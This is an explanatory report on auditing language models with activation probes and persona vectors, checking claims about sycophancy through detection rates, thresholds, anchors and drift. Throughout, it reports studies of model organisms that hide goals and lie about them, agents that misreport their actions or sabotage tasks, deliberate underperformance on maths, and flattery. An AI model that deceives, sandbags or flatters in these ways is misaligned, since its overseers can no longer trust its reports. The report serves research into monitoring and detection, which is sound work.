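When the judge could answer only yes or no, the small model's readout was better at detecting exposure and worse at detecting manifestation. When the judge gave a confidence score instead, it was clearly better on manifestation, and the two were statistically indistinguishable on exposure. In both formats, switching between the exposure and manifestation labels changed the gap between the detectors by about 0.2. However, another frontier model produced the manifestation labels, so part of the judge's lead may come from agreement between two similar models.

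A probe can detect that a model was told to behave a certain way without detecting the behaviour itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models instructed to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. The probe was probably detecting the instruction to lie, because on the two model sizes Kumar checked, it separated these examples from honest replies as well as it separated false answers from them, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 in both cases.

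Such a probe could still detect that someone has told a model to deceive. But the developer in the running example claims that its assistant does not flatter users, so the auditor needs manifestation labels. Her poems make the labeling easier because she decides in advance which ones are poor, so the raters only have to judge whether a reply praises the poem.

### Random directions and output-only detectors

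Any systematic difference between two groups of texts, such as their length or topic, can shift activations in many directions, so a direction picked at random may separate the groups quite well. If the auditor has the 256 random projections described earlier, she can calculate an AUROC for each and see where the sycophancy direction ranks. The sign of a random direction is arbitrary, so she should count an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7.

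If the sycophancy direction were no better than a random draw, its chance of beating all 256 random directions would be at most 1 in 257, or about 0.4%. Beating them is weak evidence that it measures sycophancy, because a praise direction would probably beat them too. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) cites a 2019 argument by John Hewitt and Percy Liang that even high accuracy does not show that a model represents a property, because the probe may have learned the task itself or picked up on surface features. The auditor could also ask for directions for rival explanations, such as praise or enthusiasm, and compare them with the sycophancy direction.

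Comparing a probe with an output-only detector is informative only if the detector is good. Kumar compared the probes with a classifier based on word frequencies and reported that the probes' advantage grew with model size, from 0.442 to 0.522. But on the two largest models the word classifier's AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A capable language model that reads the whole exchange would be a much stronger baseline. The auditor should ask that model about the exact behaviour and let it answer with a confidence score, since Shin's judge did best that way.

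### Lies that look the same as honest replies

Some of the best evidence for probes comes from cases where a reader cannot work out the answer from the transcript. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), and trained probes on it. In these transcripts, a reader can tell from earlier text or common knowledge whether the model's statement is false. The researchers then tested whether the probes could also detect lies about facts available only to the model.

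The researchers used eight model organisms, all based on the same 27-billion-parameter model. Each organism had been trained to have a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each organism about its own goal, so that its denial was a lie, and about goals it did not have, so that its denial was honest. They then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

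The self-report logit, their output-only baseline, compares the log-probabilities that the organism assigns to "No" and "Yes" after the same question. The detection rates below are at a 2% false-positive rate.

| Hidden goal or behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Probe detection | Self-report detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
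| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms on maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

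The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. The organism that promotes a cloud company was an especially strict test, because it had the goal only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to users on the free tier. A detector that responded to denials in general would have flagged both groups at similar rates.

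The self-report logit did about as well as the probe overall, with a median AUROC of 91.3% compared with 90.8%. The organisms denied their goals in words, but the probabilities behind their answers still revealed many of them. An auditor who can get log-probabilities should therefore try this method before negotiating for activations. On the organism that praises Anthropic researchers, though, the probe caught 42% of the lies and self-report only 7%, so self-report alone would have missed most of what the probe found.

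Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe on each organism's activations, so their results do not show how well a frozen probe would transfer between organisms. They also kept only lies that a monitor had confirmed from the organism's written reasoning, which may have excluded harder cases. At a 2% false positive rate, the median detection rate was about 40%, so the probe missed most of a typical organism's lies.

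The probes had a clearer advantage on sabotage by AI agents. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each of three large models flagged more of the harmful steps than either the model's self-report or a language model that read the model's actions.

### Changing the style, format and topic

Kumar's probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary replies. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight other styles, such as formal, poetic, sarcastic or like a pirate. Averaged over these styles, the AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than chance, on the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar argues that the probes had learned narrow stylistic cues, which larger models overwrote more completely because they follow style instructions better.

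Kumar then added four of the styles to the training set and tested on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 on the smaller model and 0.983 on the larger one, but the second experiment on the larger model also used a different layer. At that layer, a probe trained without the added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles. On the larger model, therefore, most of the recovery from 0.485 came with the change of layer, and the varied data added about 0.06.

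The format of a test can matter as much as the style. Jayabahu had models answer with letters whose meanings changed on every trial, so that a probe could not succeed by learning which letter the model was about to write. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three wordings of the follow-up question in their sabotage tests. The wording changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models of 9 billion or more in the same family.

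Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B deceived someone, then applied it to tests on other topics, two based on insider trading and one on deliberate underperformance. The AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on the new tests scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was available and the original probe used the wrong direction. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 that Goyal and colleagues found on new kinds of lie may have a similar cause.

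A better choice of direction recovered some of the loss. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most, and kept the 19 it rated most likely to apply elsewhere. Restricting the probe to those 19 raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading tests, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on underperformance.

For the sycophancy audit, the new cases might include business plans, essays and political opinions, in both cheerful and formal language. The auditor needs flattering and candid replies in every style, or style alone will separate the two. She should report the AUROC for each style and topic, because a good average can hide a topic where the direction fails.

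### Setting a threshold on innocent cases

Suppose the developer wants to flag any reply whose projection exceeds a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold using replies that don't flatter anyone, including deserved praise and cheerful criticism, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. For a 1% false-positive rate, she picks the value that 1% of the non-flattering replies exceed. She then checks it on a separate set, because a threshold tends to look better on the replies used to set it than on new ones.

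An auditor needs many cases to confirm a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is 1%, the earlier formula for random sampling gives 299 independent cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false alarm. An auditor with 50 innocent replies could see no false alarms even if the true rate were 5%.

Style affects how well a threshold works, as well as the AUROC. In an invented example, the projections of plain candid replies average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 3.83 flags 1% of them. If cheerful candid replies average 3.5 with the same standard deviation, the same threshold flags 37% of them. The AUROC within each style might still be excellent, because cheerful flattery could have higher projections too.

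The AUROC averages the detection rate over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A probe could therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and detect nothing at a threshold strict enough for practical use.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give a less extreme example in *AgentDecept*. They had AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, under pressures that might lead them to misreport what they had done. An automated judge compared each agent's report with the record of its actions. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Google's Gemini models, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 21 at a 2% rate and all 37 at 5%.

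The researchers replayed the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than Gemini's. An outside auditor could do the same without the developer's help, so this kind of probe is another output-only detector to compare with the developer's readout.

### How many flags are true

Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate gives the probability that a flagged run is deceptive. That also depends on the prevalence π, the share of all runs that are deceptive. With detection rate D and false-positive rate F, the share of flags that are true is

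πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an agent deceives its user in 1% of runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 are deceptive and 9,900 are honest. If the probe from *AgentDecept* flags 18.9% of the deceptive runs and 1% of the honest ones, it flags about 19 deceptive runs and 99 honest ones. About 16% of the flagged runs are therefore deceptive.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true |
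|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| 5% | 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |

The strictest of the three thresholds, 1%, is not the best, because moving to 2% doubles the false alarms but triples the number of deceptive runs caught.

The 16% is uncertain because the detection rate comes from only 37 deceptive runs. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 10% to 34%, which puts the share of flagged runs that are deceptive between about 9% and 26%. The 16% is also probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues measured false positives per turn, and runs averaged 16 turns across all the agents they tested. If false alarms occurred independently at each turn, about 15% of honest runs would contain at least one. The probe would then raise nearly 1,500 false alarms in 10,000 runs, and only about 1% of flagged runs would be deceptive. Real false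 alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the true share should fall between 1% and 16%. An auditor who wants to flag whole runs should measure the false positive rate per run.

Prevalence has an even larger effect. Among the runs that the judge in *AgentDecept* could decide, it found deception in 24.8% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none of the 472 by Claude Opus 5. If the probe flagged 1% of honest runs and worked equally well on both models, about 86% of the flags on Gemini would be true, while every flag on Claude would be false. Flattery may be much more common than 1% in replies to users who show their own work. At a prevalence of 10%, the same detection and false-positive rates would make about 68% of flags true.

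Even at 1% prevalence, the auditor can use flags to decide which runs to read first. Under the more favourable assumption about false alarms, she would find about 19 deceptive runs among the 118 flagged ones, compared with about one in a random sample of 118. She learns much less from the absence of a flag, which lowers the probability that a run is deceptive only from 1% to 0.8%.

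## Reading trait levels and changes between versions

A sycophancy direction that passes these tests separates flattering replies from candid ones. To support the developer's claims about level and change, its projections must also rise and fall with the amount of flattery in the replies, in the same way for both versions.

### Projections and judged behaviour

The persona vectors study concentrated on "evil", sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). For each trait, Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and combined them with different user questions. The researchers measured the projection onto the trait's persona vector before the model began its reply, and an automated judge scored how strongly the reply showed the trait. Higher projections went with higher scores, so the projection partly predicted how strongly the trait would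 appear in the reply.

In a second set of experiments, closer to the auditor's problem, the researchers fine-tuned the models on datasets that induce bad traits. One dataset, made of wrong answers to maths problems, made a model more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Anthropic describes the changes in behaviour, including unintended ones, as "strongly correlated" with shifts along the relevant persona vectors. This supports reading a fall in the projection as a fall in sycophancy, at least for the two small models in the study. But these datasets were chosen for their strong effects, and an ordinary update may change sycophancy only slightly while changing many other things.

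The researchers also used the vectors to predict how training would change a trait. For each dataset, they calculated a "projection difference", which is how much further along the vector its replies lie than the replies the model would have written itself. Datasets with larger differences produced models that showed more of the trait. The method also worked on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Training on the conversations with the highest projection differences produced more of the trait than training on random ones, even after a language model had removed the conversations that openly showed the trait.

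An auditor could ask for the sycophancy projection difference of an update's training data, which measures how much further the data lies along the sycophancy vector than the old version's own replies. If the developer reports that sycophancy fell but the data lies further towards sycophancy, she has a reason to investigate. Agreement between the reported change and the projection difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flawed vector would distort both.

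### What else enters the average

A projection depends on the layer where it is measured, as well as on its arbitrary unit and zero. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with copies fine-tuned to have particular personalities. On a personality questionnaire, the cosine similarity between the original's activations and a copy's fell steadily with depth, with larger and more varied drops after layer 16. A developer would probably report a smaller change between the same two models if it measured at an early layer than at a late one.

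The prompts matter at least as much. On maths problems, the same comparison found no significant difference between the original model and the copies. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that a model's position along a direction linked to its default assistant character moves with deliberate prompting and drifts in some natural conversations. Anthropic noticed that some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activate the sycophancy vector. If such requests averaged 6 in the running example and made up a tenth of a new test set, they would raise the average from 1.8 to 2.2 with no change in the model.

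The size of the activations also enters the result. If θ is the angle between an activation h and the direction v, the projection is

s = ‖h‖ cos θ

so a longer activation at the same angle has a larger projection. Most language models rescale activations before each further step of processing, which means that two versions can have activations of different sizes and still write nearly the same replies.

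Dividing the projection by ‖h‖ gives the cosine, but the cosine can change even when the projection doesn't. The toy activation (2, 1, 3) has a projection of 3 on v = (0, 3, 4) and a cosine of 0.80. If its first entry grows from 2 to 6, the projection is still 3, because v's first entry is 0, but the cosine falls to 0.44. A developer that reported cosines could therefore show a large fall in "sycophancy" because activations had grown in some unrelated direction.

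### A difference of ten standard errors

Suppose the developer updates the assistant again. On 200 prompts, the released version, A, has an average projection of 1.8, and the update, B, has an average of 2.4. The standard deviations are 0.51 and 0.68, or about 0.6 when pooled. Treating the two sets of replies as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.51²/200 + 0.68²/200) ≈ 0.06

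The difference of 0.6 is ten standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. More sycophancy could explain it, but so could a one-third increase in the size of every activation, which would raise A's average from 1.8 to 2.4 and its standard deviation from 0.51 to 0.68.

The auditor can separate these explanations with anchors, which are readings taken under prompts meant to suppress or elicit the trait. The developer runs both versions on the same 200 questions with a system prompt that forbids flattery, and again with one that demands it. These figures are invented:

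| Average projection | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that suppress flattery | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary prompts | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Prompts that elicit flattery | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Position between the anchors | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If m is the average on ordinary prompts, and l and u are the lower and upper anchors, the position is

x = (m − l) / (u − l)

Version A's projection is 1.2/6 of the way from suppressed to elicited flattery, and version B's is 1.6/8 of the way. Both equal one fifth, so the anchored figures show no sign of a change. A shift of the zero point doesn't affect this comparison either. If B's projection equals a·s + c wherever A's is s, subtracting the suppressed level removes c, and dividing by the distance between the suppressed and elicited levels removes a.

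Anchors are averages too, so they add some uncertainty. If each anchor comes from 200 replies with the same spread as the ordinary ones, the difference between the two positions has a standard error of about 0.011. The auditor could then be 95% confident that the position changed by no more than about 0.02 in either direction.

She can also test the scaling explanation on the same text. The developer runs stored transcripts through both versions, using the replay method described earlier, and she plots B's projections against A's. If the activations have only grown in scale, the points lie close to a line through the origin with a slope of 4/3. Wide scatter would show that something else had changed.

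A trait's position depends partly on how extreme the anchor prompts are, so the auditor has to use the same prompts for both versions. A position of 0.20 does not mean that the assistant flatters users in 20% of its replies.

### Attaching anchors to a judge's scores

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turned anchoring into a way to measure personality. They call their method Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, or PVNI. It uses a positive, a negative and a neutral prompt for each trait, which give average activations h₊, h₋ and h₀. The persona vector is v = h₊ − h₋, and the interpolation weight is

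x = (h₀ − h₋)·v / (v·v)

Dividing the top and bottom by ‖v‖ turns each dot product into a difference between projections, so this weight is the same as the position in the table above. PVNI then converts it to a score from 0 to 100. An automated judge scores the replies to the positive and negative prompts, giving averages r₊ and r₋, and the result is

r = r₋ + x(r₊ − r₋)

If the judge gave a flattery score of 5 to version A's suppressed replies and 85 to its elicited replies, a position of 0.20 would become a score of 21.

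Building the vector for PVNI requires the activations, but the auditor can calculate x without them if she has the three average projections. She can also arrange her own judging of the anchor replies.

Ma and colleagues tested PVNI on three open models and the Big Five personality traits, changing the questions or instructions ten times. PVNI's scores always varied less than those from the other methods. For the extraversion of Qwen-2.5-7B, the standard deviation across sets of questions was 2.5 points with PVNI, 15.3 when the judge scored ordinary replies, and 10.5 and 12.8 with two self-report questionnaires. For agreeableness, though, the standard deviation was almost the same with PVNI (0.68) as with the judge (0.69).

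A PVNI score can be stable and still be wrong. PVNI never has the neutral replies judged, so it can't correct the score if the model behaves differently from what interpolation predicts. For neuroticism, Llama-3-8B got a PVNI score of 32, but the judge gave its ordinary replies 12. The auditor has the assistant's ordinary replies, so she can make the same comparison for sycophancy. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the interpolation.

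The published claims also became narrower. The January preprint criticised questionnaires for not separating performed personas from "intrinsic dispositions". In the peer-reviewed version from July, Ma and colleagues refer instead to "protocol-conditioned behavioral bias", a tendency under a particular test procedure. Auditors should likewise limit a finding about an anchored projection to the procedure that produced it.

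### When anchors fail

The upper anchor depends on how much the model flatters when instructed to. Suppose a third version, C, has the same averages as A on suppressing and ordinary prompts, 0.6 and 1.8, but its developer has trained it to resist instructions to flatter. C's upper anchor is 3.6, compared with 6.6 for A, so its position is 0.40. C appears twice as sycophantic as A, although their ordinary replies have the same average projection.

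Having a judge score the anchor replies can correct this. If the judge gives C's elicited replies 45 instead of 85, PVNI's formula gives 5 + 0.40 × 40 = 21, the same score as for A. The correction is exact here because the invented scores rise in proportion to the projection. If a judge ignored mild compliments and scored gushing praise harshly, the correction would be only approximate. Any preference the judge has for a style would also affect the score through the anchors.

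Some models refuse to produce an upper anchor. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an "evil" vector from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b because it would not write positive examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil". They instead took a vector from a public variant fine-tuned to be less scrupulous and added it to the original model's activations. The judge's average score for evil then rose as high as 61.6 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 44. They did not compare this with the effect of random vectors of the same length, so some of the increase may not be specific to the trait. An auditor who borrowed a direction from another model would also have to show that it meant the same thing in both models.

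The position is also misleading when ordinary replies lie far from the line between the anchors. If the anchors are at (0, 0) and (6, 0) and the ordinary average is at (1.2, 5), the position is 0.20, even though the average is 5 units from that line. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this distance is small. The auditor cannot calculate this distance from the projections, but the developer can calculate and report it.

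PVNI also clips the position to the range from 0 to 1. A version that flattered users more without instructions than with them could have a position of 1.3, which clipping would reduce to 1. An auditor should ask for the unclipped value, because a value outside the range shows that the model's behaviour does not fall between the anchors.

### Comparing prompts within one model

When two prompts are sent to the same model, the weights, direction, layer and scale stay the same, so a difference between the prompts' projections is easier to interpret than a difference between model versions. The monitoring experiment in the persona vectors study compared prompts this way, but a correlation across such varied system prompts can be misleading.

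In an invented example, half of a model's replies follow a system prompt that discourages flattery, and half follow one that encourages it. In the first half, the projections average 1 and the judge's flattery scores average 10. In the second half, the averages are 5 and 80. Within each half, the standard deviation is 1 for the projections and 15 for the scores, and the two are uncorrelated. Across all the replies, the correlation is

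(2 × 35) / (√(2² + 1²) × √(35² + 15²)) ≈ 0.82

The projection shows which system prompt the model received but gives no further information about how much a reply flatters. The developer's 400 prompts don't differ in this way, because they all ask for a judgement of the user's work or opinion, so the relevant correlation is the one between projection and flattery among similar prompts. The auditor can calculate it without further access by having people rate the 400 replies for flattery and comparing the ratings with the projections.

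Trait levels are easier to read from persona scores for some traits than for others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used a language model to write five system prompts at each of five levels of each trait, then fitted a line relating the level to the persona score. The scores rose with the level, but the relationship was notably weak for hallucination. The levels describe the behavior requested in the prompts rather than the model's actual behavior, so they are exposure labels in Shin's sense.

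A system prompt can also change what the direction measures. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors while the model played different personas, and found that it encoded traits such as assertiveness differently depending on the persona. How well probes worked varied along with these differences. A sycophancy direction from the default assistant may therefore measure sycophancy poorly when a business customer has told the assistant to act as a sales representative. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by comparing close variants of a prompt, such as one that presents a poem as the user's and one that presents the same poem as a stranger's.

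### Frozen and re-extracted directions

A developer comparing two versions of a model can apply the old version's direction to both or extract a new direction from the new version. In an example with two-entry activation vectors, version A's candid replies average (0, 0) and its flattering replies average (5, 0). Version B's averages are (0, 0) and (3, 4), so it represents flattery just as strongly but in a different direction. In both versions, ordinary replies lie 40% of the way from the candid average to the flattering one.

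| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation on ordinary replies | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Projection onto A's direction (frozen) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Projection onto each version's own direction (re-extracted) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Frozen projection, anchored | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Measured on the frozen direction alone, sycophancy appears to have fallen by 40%. Anchoring corrects this error. On A's direction, B's candid replies project to 0 and its flattering replies to 3, so B's reading of 1.2 is 0.40 of the way from candid to flattering. This works while the two directions still overlap, as they do here with a cosine of 0.6. If the cosine were near zero, B's two anchors would almost coincide, and small random errors in them would make the position meaningless.

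*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some idea of how much a direction can change as a model trains. The researchers extracted vectors from successive checkpoints of one base model and used each to steer a different model, Apertus-8B, which was kept fixed. For one trait, the vector from the finished base model raised the judge's score by 11.3 points. A vector from a checkpoint with about 1% less training raised it by 7.9, and one from halfway through by 4.8. The effect didn't grow steadily with training, since a vector from a fifth of the way through raised the score by only 1.0 and a much earlier one by 5.2. These figures come from steering another model, not from projections, and pretraining changes a model far more than a typical update does. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a direction means the same thing in two versions of a model because they share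 a name.

Re-extraction follows the trait if its direction moves. But if B gives only mild compliments when told to flatter, its new direction runs from candour to mild compliments. The developer could also extract several directions and report the one with the lowest average. The auditor should have the developer commit to the extraction prompts and procedure beforehand, then ask for both the frozen and the re-extracted results, with anchors. She should also ask for the cosine between the two directions, which reveals neither of them.

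If the frozen and re-extracted positions both fall, the case for a real change is much stronger. If only the re-extracted position falls, either the trait's direction has moved or the new contrast has changed, and the auditor has to check the replies to find out which.

### Drift without a change in behaviour

Work on subliminal learning tests a fixed trait direction against a model's behaviour. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a hidden preference writes apparently unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on that text picks up the preference. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) fixed a trait direction in the student before training and tracked how far the student moved along it.

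They calculated the movement from log-probabilities instead of activations. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are lists of the log-probabilities that the student assigns to a fixed set of answers before and after training, the drift is

w·(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)

where w is a fixed list of weights. An auditor with log-probabilities for both versions could compute a similar number with no access to hidden layers. These are some of the average results after ordinary fine-tuning:

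| Student and trait | Drift | Behaviour before | Behaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prefers whales | 12.2 | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| Qwen, prefers owls | 7.4 | 1.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen, prefers cats | 3.9 | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, malicious replies | 1.6 | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama, prefers owls | 7.8 | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama, prefers tigers | 4.7 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Llama, prefers whales | 4.3 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

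Among these three animal preferences on Qwen, a larger drift went with a larger change in behaviour. Llama drifted further towards tigers than Qwen did towards cats, yet its preference hardly changed. A drift of 1.6 towards malicious replies on Qwen went with a far larger change in behaviour than a drift of 4.3 towards whales on Llama. The outcomes varied widely between runs; the 30.7% for owls has a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

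Liu and colleagues interpret the Llama results as drift too small to change behaviour. If that is right, a shift in the projection could warn an auditor about a trait before it appears in replies. But the projection could also have moved for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the animal tests cannot fully separate these explanations. The auditor should report such a shift as a change in the readout and test the model's behaviour with stronger prompts.

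A model's behavior can also change when its average drift is zero. The researchers trained other students with a penalty that kept the drift within a narrow band. In the malicious-reply test on Qwen, the average drift was then 0.00, and the rate of malicious replies fell from 29.5% to 6.4%. But the model gave no such replies before training, so an auditor who saw only the drift would have wrongly concluded that nothing had changed.

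### Comparing different models

Comparing two developers' models is much harder. Their activations may have different numbers of entries, and even if the numbers match, the fifth entry in one model need not correspond to the fifth in the other. The Apertus-8B results show that one model's vector can steer another, but they do not put the models' projections on the same scale. Each model therefore needs its own direction, and a projection of 1.8 on one cannot be compared with 2.4 on the other. Anchoring puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ends of that scale depend on how each model responds to the anchor prompts.

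In Ma and colleagues' results, an auditor would get a different answer about which of two models was more extraverted depending on the method. PVNI gave extraversion scores of 43 to Qwen-2.5-7B and 51 to Llama-3-8B, and both self-report questionnaires also put Llama higher. When the judge scored ordinary replies, Qwen scored higher, at 59 to 39, though its score varied a great deal between sets of questions.

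Zeng and colleagues compared judge scores rather than projections in their audit. They extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, then steered each model with each vector at increasing strengths and had a judge score the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points, and intractable if it started below 70 and barely rose, or if the model would not produce usable examples.

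| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour as a clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and character | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Work as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Sycophancy was steerable in both models, and it was among the five traits that steering raised most in gpt-oss-20b. This shows that steering can make the models more sycophantic, but not that their sycophancy is low without steering, because a trait with an unsteered score of 65 could also count as steerable.

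Zeng and colleagues treat differences between Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b as exploratory because the models differ in family, size and training. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, so it graded its own replies in half of the audit. Steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so auditors would not get comparable readouts by asking two developers for the same layer.

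The most useful result for an outside auditor may be a simple screen that needs only prompts and replies. It used the judge's scores for unsteered replies to 20 to 40 prompts, and classified a trait as intractable if the model refused to produce examples. It matched the full procedure's labels for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b, though some of that agreement is built in because the same cutoff of 70 helps define the labels. The prompts and replies also provide a common scale for comparing two models, if the auditor uses the same questions and an independent judge.

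### Overlap with refusal

A sycophancy projection can also move because a correlated trait has changed. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60. When the researchers steered a model towards nervousness, carelessness rose 18% as much as nervousness did. Anyone tracking only the carelessness score would have seen it rise without knowing that the change began with nervousness.

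Overlap with refusal is especially concerning because developers often adjust what a model refuses between versions. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique that adds a persona vector to a model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that the model has less need to learn the trait from the data. They fine-tuned three models on data that causes hallucination, increased the vector's strength from 0 to 3, and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that succeeded.

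| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors "may be partly entangled with refusal behavior". Another explanation they offer is that the hallucination data had weakened refusal and the vector counteracted this. Each result comes from a single run. With the sycophancy vector, the changes in refusal were small and differed in direction across safety tests, so the evidence of overlap with refusal is weaker for sycophancy, the trait in the running example.

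How much a trait's direction overlaps with the refusal direction probably depends on the trait. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that on Llama-3.1-8B, conscientiousness points most strongly away from refusal and neuroticism points towards it. It also found that the angles among the Big Five directions are similar across four models.

The auditor can measure how much overlap matters if the developer also reports projections onto a refusal direction. Write ρ for the cosine between the sycophancy and refusal directions, and s and q for an activation's projections onto them. The projection onto the part of the sycophancy direction that is perpendicular to refusal is

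(s − ρq) / √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose ρ is −0.3 and an update lowers the average sycophancy projection from 2.4 to 1.8 while raising the average refusal projection from 1 to 3. The adjusted value is 2.7/0.954, or about 2.83, for both versions, so movement along the refusal direction accounts for the whole fall in the sycophancy projection.

Sycophancy may still have changed, because the adjustment removes any part of the change that refusal and candour share. Declining to praise a bad business plan, for example, is both. If the new version does decline more often, the auditor can read those replies and decide whether it was refusing to flatter or refusing to help.

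## Judging claims of absence and claims of cause

A developer whose model's sycophancy projection has fallen might go further and claim that the new version does not flatter users at all, or that it flatters them less because its activations moved along the sycophancy direction. An auditor can support the first claim only if the absence of high scores is evidence that the model does not flatter users. To support the second, someone has to change the activations and see whether the replies change.

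### What a clean result bounds

Suppose the auditor collects 300 independent replies and the readout flags none of them. If the model's true flag rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. She can therefore be 95% confident that the flag rate on prompts like these is below 1%. If none of n replies are flagged, the upper bound is approximately 3/n.

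The trait itself can be much more common than the flags. If a share π of replies show the trait and the readout detects a share D of those, it flags at least πD of all replies. An upper bound on the flag rate, p_max, therefore gives

π ≤ p_max / D

With the 18.9% detection rate from *AgentDecept*, the upper bound on how often the trait occurs is 0.99%/0.189, or about 5.3%. A model that deceived its user in one run out of 20 could therefore still produce 300 clean cases. To lower the bound to 1%, the auditor would need nearly 1,600 clean cases. The detection rate is also uncertain. If it is 10%, the lower end of its confidence interval, the bound from 300 cases is about 10%.

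A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate should nearly always flag at least one of 300 replies without flattery, so a result with no flags can be a warning. Scores may run lower on the auditor's prompts than on the replies used to set the threshold, and the detection rate may have dropped as well. She can check by mixing in transcripts that she knows contain flattery. If the readout flags only 5 of 50, she should use 10% for D rather than the rate the developer measured on its own examples.

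The cases also have to be independent. Ten replies to each of 30 prompts may count as only 30 independent cases if the model responds the same way to every copy of a prompt. The bound on the flag rate then rises to 9.5%.

### Inputs, layers, tokens and directions

The bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and only to the layer, tokens and direction used for the readout. For example, a test on three hundred requests for feedback on poems puts no bound on how often the model flatters someone in a long conversation about a divorce.

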